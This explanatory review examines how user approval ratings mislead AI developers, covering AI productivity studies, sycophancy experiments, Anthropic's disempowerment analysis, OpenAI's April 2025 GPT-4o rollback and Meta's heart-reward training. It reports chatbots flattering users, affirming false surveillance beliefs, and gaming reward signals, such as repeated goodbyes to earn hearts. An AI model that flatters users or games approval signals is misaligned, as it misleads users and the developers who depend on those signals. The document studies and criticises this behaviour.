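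Self-reported gains are sometimes lower than calculated ones. In a study of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The calculated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person. Several of the staff also estimated their own gains over a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated ones. The staff were probably closer to the truth, because the model's time estimates were longer than people's in most of the cases METR checked.

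Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to work out what this might mean for research:

U = M^β

Here U is the increase in a researcher's output, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, U falls to about 2.1. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff had estimated a median fourfold gain in their own output.

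METR later examined Anthropic from the inside, using staff surveys and performance data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The estimate also covers the whole company's progress, which depends on computing power as well as people, so it doesn't directly show whether staff assessed themselves accurately.

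METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI and the same task, so participants didn't have to work by hand and couldn't hold back a favourite task. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the trial only compares one model with another, on one task, so it doesn't measure how much either improves on having no AI.

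### Where feelings and measurements agree

Self-reports and measurements sometimes agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive. In logs from their code editors, the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The logs give the self-reports some support, but it is fairly weak, because typing more is a poor measure of getting more done. The tools were also not assigned at random, so users may have differed from non-users in other ways.

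The gap also appears across the wider research. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found mostly positive effects on productivity, but positive results were most common in studies that asked people for their impressions. Objective measures gave more neutral and negative results. In *Vibe Coding*, self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the highest and independent measurements the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Part of that difference must come from comparing different tools and kinds of work. The first METR trial is better evidence of error in self-reports, because the beliefs and the measurements came from the same people.

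The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed programmers at one company and found high satisfaction with AI assistants but fairly modest reported time savings. Someone who looked only at the satisfaction scores could easily have assumed the savings were large. Asking about time separates liking a tool from thinking it saves time, though the METR trial shows that people's answers can still be wrong.

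People can also be right about their own work and still give a misleading picture of the whole job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of programming work at 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' output of software did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check each change before it goes in. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A programmer who reports that AI speeds up their coding may be correct, but some of the extra work falls on a reviewer who never receives the feedback form.

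## Personal advice: approval of answers that weaken judgement

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, only the person asking can rate the answer, and any rating usually comes before they have done anything about the quarrel. It can show whether they liked the answer, but not whether the advice was fair or what happened when they followed it.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

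*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily 11 language models sided with their users, then tested the effect on people in two experiments. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment. The 11 models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

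The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional advice columnists had already answered. The human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, a rate of about 87%, because the charts show each model's difference from the human rate. The figures exclude answers that did not clearly take a side, which left only 885 answers for a typical model.

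The models also read 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had found the poster at fault, but the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given much the same result, so this figure alone can't show whether the models were flattering people or just judging badly. When the models responded to descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, 47% of the answers that took a side approved of the act.

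### What agreement did to people

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. The researchers picked disputes in which the forum had blamed the post's author and GPT-4o had not. Some participants read GPT-4o's agreeing reply, while others read a version rewritten to follow the forum's reasoning. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the other varied whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written it.

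In the third experiment, people discussed a real past conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The agreeing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

The table shows the estimated effect of agreement compared with disagreement, in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair the conflict combines three questions about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour.

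| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also examined messages that participants had written to the other person in the dispute. Of the participants whose model had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose model had agreed. A developer using ratings to judge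 an A/B test would have chosen the agreeing model, and would similarly have dropped the writing panels that improved people's proposals.

The ratings were also a poor guide to how much influence an answer had. People rated replies higher for quality and trust when they thought a person had written them, but neither the supposed source nor a warmer tone made a detectable difference to how far a reply changed their view of the dispute. In the live chat, participants called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one, so asking users whether the advice was biased would probably have revealed very little.

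These experiments compare agreement with disagreement but neither with a balanced answer, which is an important weakness. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because agreement made people surer of themselves and how much because disagreement made them doubt themselves.

Another problem with the live chat is that the disagreeing model condemned people's actions whatever they had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the model probably told some fairly blameless people that they had behaved badly, and they had good reason to rate it poorly. But this can't fully explain the low ratings, because the gap in quality ratings was larger in the imagined disputes, where the disagreeing reply matched the forum's verdict.

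All the results also come from questions asked straight after a single conversation. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

### Looking for harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* reports a search for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The study measures "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could leave someone believing something false, adopting moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. In some of the worst cases, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were spying on them, pronounced a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, or wrote romantic messages that the user seems to have sent word for word. The researchers usually could assess only the potential for harm, because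 a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

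The grader's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale, that agreement is good enough for comparing topics but not for establishing the rate of something so rare. If the grader wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for false beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate.

### Thumbs before and after regret

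The researchers then graded a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its moral verdicts and suffered for it.

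This is probably because users in the second group had learned of their mistake and those in the first had not. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message drafted by Claude may learn within minutes that it was a mistake. Someone who comes to believe that their neighbours are following them may never get such clear evidence, because each new coincidence seems to confirm the belief. In the December conversations, some people with false beliefs had lost money or damaged relationships, yet most still believed what Claude had told them and so had no reason to press thumbs-down.

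However, part of this contrast must come from how the grader recognised harm. It often identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People who write the first are likely to press thumbs-down, and people who write the second are likely to press thumbs-up. Someone who sent a drafted message and was glad of it would not have counted as harmed. The comparison therefore can't show how often people regret following Claude's advice, but it does support the narrower conclusion that thumbs ratings are unlikely to reveal a harm until the user has noticed it.

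Even regret will often go unrecorded, because people would have to return to the same conversation days later to report it.

The higher approval of flagged conversations may also partly reflect who chose to rate them. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, whether their conversation is flagged or ordinary. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, 80% of those ratings will be positive. If satisfied users are one and a half times as likely as dissatisfied users to rate flagged conversations, 86% of those ratings will be positive, even though the satisfaction rate is the same.

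Differences in topic could have had a similar effect, since users see bad code fail but may not see the harm from bad marriage advice. The researchers found the same pattern across all topics, which makes this explanation less likely. But they could not tell how the same person would have rated a less agreeable answer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fill some of that gap because they randomly assigned who received agreement. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that users would rate some harmful advice highly, though neither shows how much a real product's score would rise.

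An overall score can also hide this kind of change. The thumbs-up share of Claude's ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample. Flagged conversations stayed below 10% of that sample, so they could have caused only two or three points of the eleven-point rise. Better answers to ordinary questions or changes in who was rating probably explain much of the rest.

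### Would training on approval make it worse?

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the experiments also published in *Science*, describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer. That is plausible when a company rewards its model for thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT update of April 2025. It is less certain for other training methods, because Yang and colleagues found a lot of sycophancy before any training on preferences.

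*Who's in Charge?* includes a more direct test. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They applied best-of-n sampling with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the selected answer was disempowering.

This is mildly reassuring, because the raw thumbs ratings seemed to favour such answers and the reward model did not. But the reward model also did little to steer Claude away from them, so a developer could not have relied on it to remove the problem.

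### Who decides what good advice is?

Users may have reasonable grounds for liking these answers, even if their ratings look mistaken by the researchers' standard of good advice. Someone who has just ended a relationship may want comfort rather than a balanced assessment. If they rate a kind answer highly, they are correctly reporting that it comforted them. The company would be mistaken to take that rating as evidence that the answer described the relationship accurately.

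An outside judge can also be wrong. In one of the 360 test conversations, the user hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, has a report due at five, and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The grader marked this as disempowering. It preferred an answer with much the same advice, plus a reminder that the user knew their own situation best and a question about what sounded doable. The reward model scored the first answer higher, 0.84 against −0.14, and many tired and hungry users would surely prefer it too.

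The researchers acknowledge that this grader was noisy and sometimes graded identical advice differently because of such phrases. The example shows how easily a grader can misclassify decisive advice as domination, but it does not discredit the thumbs results, because the researchers used different instructions to grade the real conversations. They also acknowledge that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

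The objection is stronger against some findings than others. When people say they regret sending a message, they are judging by their own standard, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them. When someone believes in a surveillance plot that does not exist, the belief can be checked against the facts. Moral judgements are harder to assess because the forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its mostly anonymous members. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their results, all from participants in the United States, may not hold elsewhere. And a person whose friend has treated them badly may do better to walk away than to repair the relationship, so an answer that made them less willing to apologise could have been good advice.

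Anthropic has since tried to improve Claude's advice without relying on users' approval. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users had pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% when they had not. Pushing back is a form of feedback, and it sometimes seems to have made Claude's answers more agreeable rather than better.

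Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people push back and had Claude produce two answers to each. A second copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

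The test conversations came from users who had pressed a thumbs button, which sends the whole conversation to Anthropic. Even if many of the ratings were misleading, they were useful because they supplied real conversations that could be judged separately. But this method replaces the user's assessment with another AI model's. Less sycophancy also doesn't guarantee better advice, because a model could learn to disagree with people who are right.

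There is little evidence about what happens to people later. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Anthropic proposes to interview people after they receive guidance from Claude. An interviewer could ask a month later whether they had sent the message and whether they were glad they had. This would reveal many regrets that thumbs ratings miss, and the user would still be the judge. It would work less well for false beliefs, because someone still convinced that the neighbours are following them would probably say that Claude had been right.

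## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs as training signal and release test

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on thumbs ratings and released it after a small trial group seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the chatbot was flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging rash decisions.

OpenAI published one account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details about the release tests in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

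The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately about unearned praise. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

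### How a new reward can change which answer wins

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer among the things it considers. It has not given the formula, but the simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted average:

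R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

Here P is the score from the primary signal, T is the score from a signal based on thumbs, and w is the weight on thumbs.

Suppose someone asks whether to lend their savings to a cousin who wants to open a restaurant. An honest answer points out that the cousin has no lease or budget, while a flattering one praises the user's generosity and the cousin's vision. Suppose also that the primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

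| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The honest answer loses once the weight on thumbs passes one third. The primary signal still scores it higher by the same margin, but that margin counts for less. This is probably what OpenAI meant when it wrote that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That wording also implies that the model already tended toward sycophancy, as did the open models that Yang and colleagues studied.

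Even a small weight on thumbs can matter. If the honest answer scored only 0.02 higher on the primary signal, a 10% weight would be enough to reverse the result.

Besides the thumbs reward, the update included work on fresher data and on memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately before combining them. In the example, a 20% weight on thumbs cuts the honest answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.08, so the honest answer would still win in a separate test. If a second change also cuts the lead by 0.12, it would pass its own test too, but the two changes together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

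OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Training the same update again without the thumbs reward would test how much that reward contributed, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test.

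The two accounts also differ on whether using thumbs was new. In the first, OpenAI describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models and says this update focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI says the update introduced an additional reward based on thumbs. Both accounts can be true if earlier models had learned from thumbs in some other way.

### The decision to release

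OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality in offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company's rules discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so some outside experts were surprised that OpenAI didn't have one.

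According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and ran A/B tests on those. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Picking the most popular version resembles best-of-n sampling, but selects whole models instead of single answers. User approval had therefore helped to train HH and then to select it, and OpenAI now treated the same approval as evidence that HH was ready.

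The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, however, thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and gave too much praise, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI describes the concerns more mildly, saying that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Perhaps the team discussed the problem informally without recording it as a test result. In any case, the company had some warning, and it has said that it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

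An A/B test can be weaker evidence than a few testers' impressions, because a result is informative only if a bad update would probably have produced a different one. Suppose OpenAI was initially 80% confident that the update was good, with a 20% chance that it was merely flattering. If good updates win the A/B test 90% of the time and flattering ones 85% of the time, a win raises that confidence only to 81%. If expert testers object to 10% of good updates and 60% of flattering ones, their objection would then lower it from 81% to 41%.

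These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how often testers object to good updates. If they object to 30% of them, the company should still be 68% confident. OpenAI could estimate the real rate from its records of past releases. It also could have waited a few days and checked a sample of answers for flattery, rather than ignoring the testers or abandoning the update.

### What the A/B test could not show

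The underlying fault was that OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to judge it. Approval can rise because answers are better or because they are more flattering:

change in approval = effect of better answers + effect of more flattery

Approval rises by 5 points if better answers add 5 and flattery adds nothing, but also if worse answers subtract 4 and flattery adds 9. Training on thumbs rewards both kinds of change, and an A/B test that counts thumbs gives the same result for both.

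The A/B test was still worth running, because showing real answers to new users could reveal errors in the reward model's predictions of what users like. For example, a reward model might wrongly learn that people love exclamation marks, and a trial group could have shown that they don't. But the test could not reveal where users like something that is bad for them.

OpenAI's other measures from the A/B test had much the same weakness. People who like being flattered will probably also choose the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest, return to the product more often. Good results on thumbs ratings, comparisons and return visits together were therefore little more evidence than a good result on one of them.

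OpenAI needed a test on which flattery could not raise the model's score. For example, it could have described the same quarrel to the model from each person's side and checked whether the model agreed with whoever was asking. Expert testers were also fairly independent, because OpenAI had not trained the model on their opinions and they were looking for faults.

### What users noticed after the release

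The public noticed in a weekend what the trial group had apparently missed, and it is not obvious why. One likely reason is that far more people were using the update and could compare examples online. Another is that a complaint can expose a fault even if most users disagree with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as ChatGPT's most vocal users, so the majority may have still liked the update. OpenAI says that it monitored user feedback over the weekend, but doesn't say whether the share of thumbs-up ratings fell.

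The complaints were also user feedback, but they were more useful than a count of thumbs because they described the problem. Praise could have been just as revealing to someone who read it. In March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Had these people rated their conversations, they would almost certainly have given them a thumbs-up.

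After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. A/B tests can miss this kind of drift because they usually compare a new version with the current one. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last, no single comparison will show how much more flattering the model has become over a year.

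The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update, HH, was in use for only a few days, and at least one of the fatal cases began in March, so the update can't explain all the cases. The reports also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

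OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers more say, to consider an early trial for volunteers, and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and let users choose among several personalities.

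OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports sycophancy tests of GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. On prepared conversations, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of GPT-5's answers showed 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less among paying users. These tests improved on those of April because they measured sycophancy directly instead of whether users liked the answers.

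However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the grader misses subtle flattery, a model can earn a good score by making its flattery subtle. The system card does not say whether the company used a different grader for testing. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing obvious flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against the measured behaviour could make the remaining flattery harder to notice. The drop in sycophancy in live traffic is probably too large to be explained entirely by flattery the grader missed, but a separate grader or a human check would make the result more convincing.

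OpenAI also began to rely more on outside experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October. In conversations about distress, the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI changed its use of ordinary feedback. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details. It still tracked return visits, on which HH had done well, so that measure would not have stopped the April release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal gives staff a reason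 to favour whichever version brings people back, but it doesn't show that OpenAI returned to rewarding flattery, since a better product would also attract more users.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these users wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though some business customers kept limited access until April. By February, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that figure counts all users, including those who didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. If 5% of users were paying subscribers, 2% of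 subscribers chose it on a given day.

Some of these users may have wanted the flattery back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. But a warm answer need not be sycophantic, because a kind friend can still point out that the cousin has no lease. The protests were good evidence that GPT-5 had lost something people valued, and OpenAI could restore the warmth without the automatic agreement if it measured the two separately.

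Training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language also had an unexpected effect, this time a mostly harmless one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This language also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks this was partly a feedback loop, because it used its models' answers as examples in later training.

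Users helped uncover this problem as well. After they complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Months later, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI could have caught the April 2025 problem the same way, by using its thumbs reward to score plain and flattering answers to the same questions before training a model on that reward.

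By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tests of model behaviour that could stop even its own staff from using a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concentrates on whether the model stays within security limits and the task it has been given. It doesn't mention sycophancy, though the company may still test for it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report better results on emotional reliance among users under 18 than for the previous model.

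Outside evidence is mixed on whether chatbots still give in too easily. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covers research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated disagreement led chatbots to accept obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle the question, and the users may again have noticed something the tests did not cover.

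## Meta's chatbots: training on hearts, thumbs and continued conversation

OpenAI has released few figures about the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update. Meta has published much more about training its chatbots on users' reactions, including how much weight it gave those reactions, how much approval rose and some of what got worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. To decide which reaction to train on, the researchers looked at retention, meaning whether someone was still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how many messages people sent on that first day and how often they made images. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of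 staying were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

These links are weak. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. People who like Meta AI probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so getting an extra heart from someone won't necessarily make them stay. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to retention, were plentiful enough to train on and were easy to interpret. Whether retention is a good goal is a separate question, which search engines and social networks also had to face.

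### A good predictor of hearts

The researchers trained a reward model to estimate

P(heart | conversation so far, answer)

from a million examples, a tenth of them with a heart. At about one heart per thousand answers, 100,000 hearts represent roughly 100 million answers. The other 900,000 examples counted as negatives, though many of those users had probably been satisfied and simply moved on.

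Even so, the model predicted hearts well. Given two later answers, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in live A/B tests, so before showing a new version to anyone, the company could tell fairly reliably whether it would earn more hearts.

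But hearts can be predictable and still be a poor measure of a chatbot's quality. Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Hearts were also easier to predict for the ten versions because Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts.

### Training for hearts

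The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model, which differed only in whether hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from paid annotators. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the best score. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no answer was scored on both hearts and helpfulness, but the rewards still had competing effects on the same model.

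Meta tested the three versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from prepared prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
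| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions.

The headline gain of 28% amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts. The uncertainty is therefore larger than these intervals show, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

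Han and colleagues put the falls in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but percentages are hard to interpret for a score with no natural zero. The usual way to read such scores is through the difference between two answers:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

A difference of 0.25 means annotators would choose the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 means about 52%. The loss at the higher weight is modest.

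The share of answers with a heart also rose by only 0.028 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the differences that had linked hearts to retention. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the increase would raise a user's odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The paper does not report whether retention changed.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often give a heart as they are leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model picked up this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye, even though the goodbyes weren't what had earned the hearts. In one conversation, a user greeted it, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly.

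The added goodbyes explain little of the extra approval. If they had earned hearts at twice the usual rate, as goodbyes did in the training data, they would have raised the rate of hearts by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks and good wishes. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers stayed about the same length.

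This is over-optimisation in a live product. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, checking with the true judge would have exposed the problem, but at Meta real users responded as the reward model predicted. Hearts were a poor measure of good answers, and only other evidence, such as the helpfulness score and a count of goodbyes, revealed this.

Han and colleagues found no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight, although "bye" had become nearly three times as common at that weight too. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. The model should then still be able to say goodbye when someone is leaving, but not in reply to "hello".

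### Do annotators know better?

The helpfulness score also has a weakness, because it reflects the judgement of annotators who follow a company's guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators do not represent users, who have their own goals and values. The objection is fair, and BlenderBot's users and paid workers had also often disagreed. Someone who has had a bad day may prefer a few kind words to an annotator's ideal answer, and may not want to be asked "How can I help you further?" again.

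The drop in helpfulness is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. The repeated goodbyes are harder to defend by anyone's standard. Hearts also don't represent users well, since only one answer in a thousand receives one and they are concentrated in emotional conversations.

Another team at Meta relied mainly on annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Annotators chose the more engaging of two answers, and the team trained a reward model on their choices.

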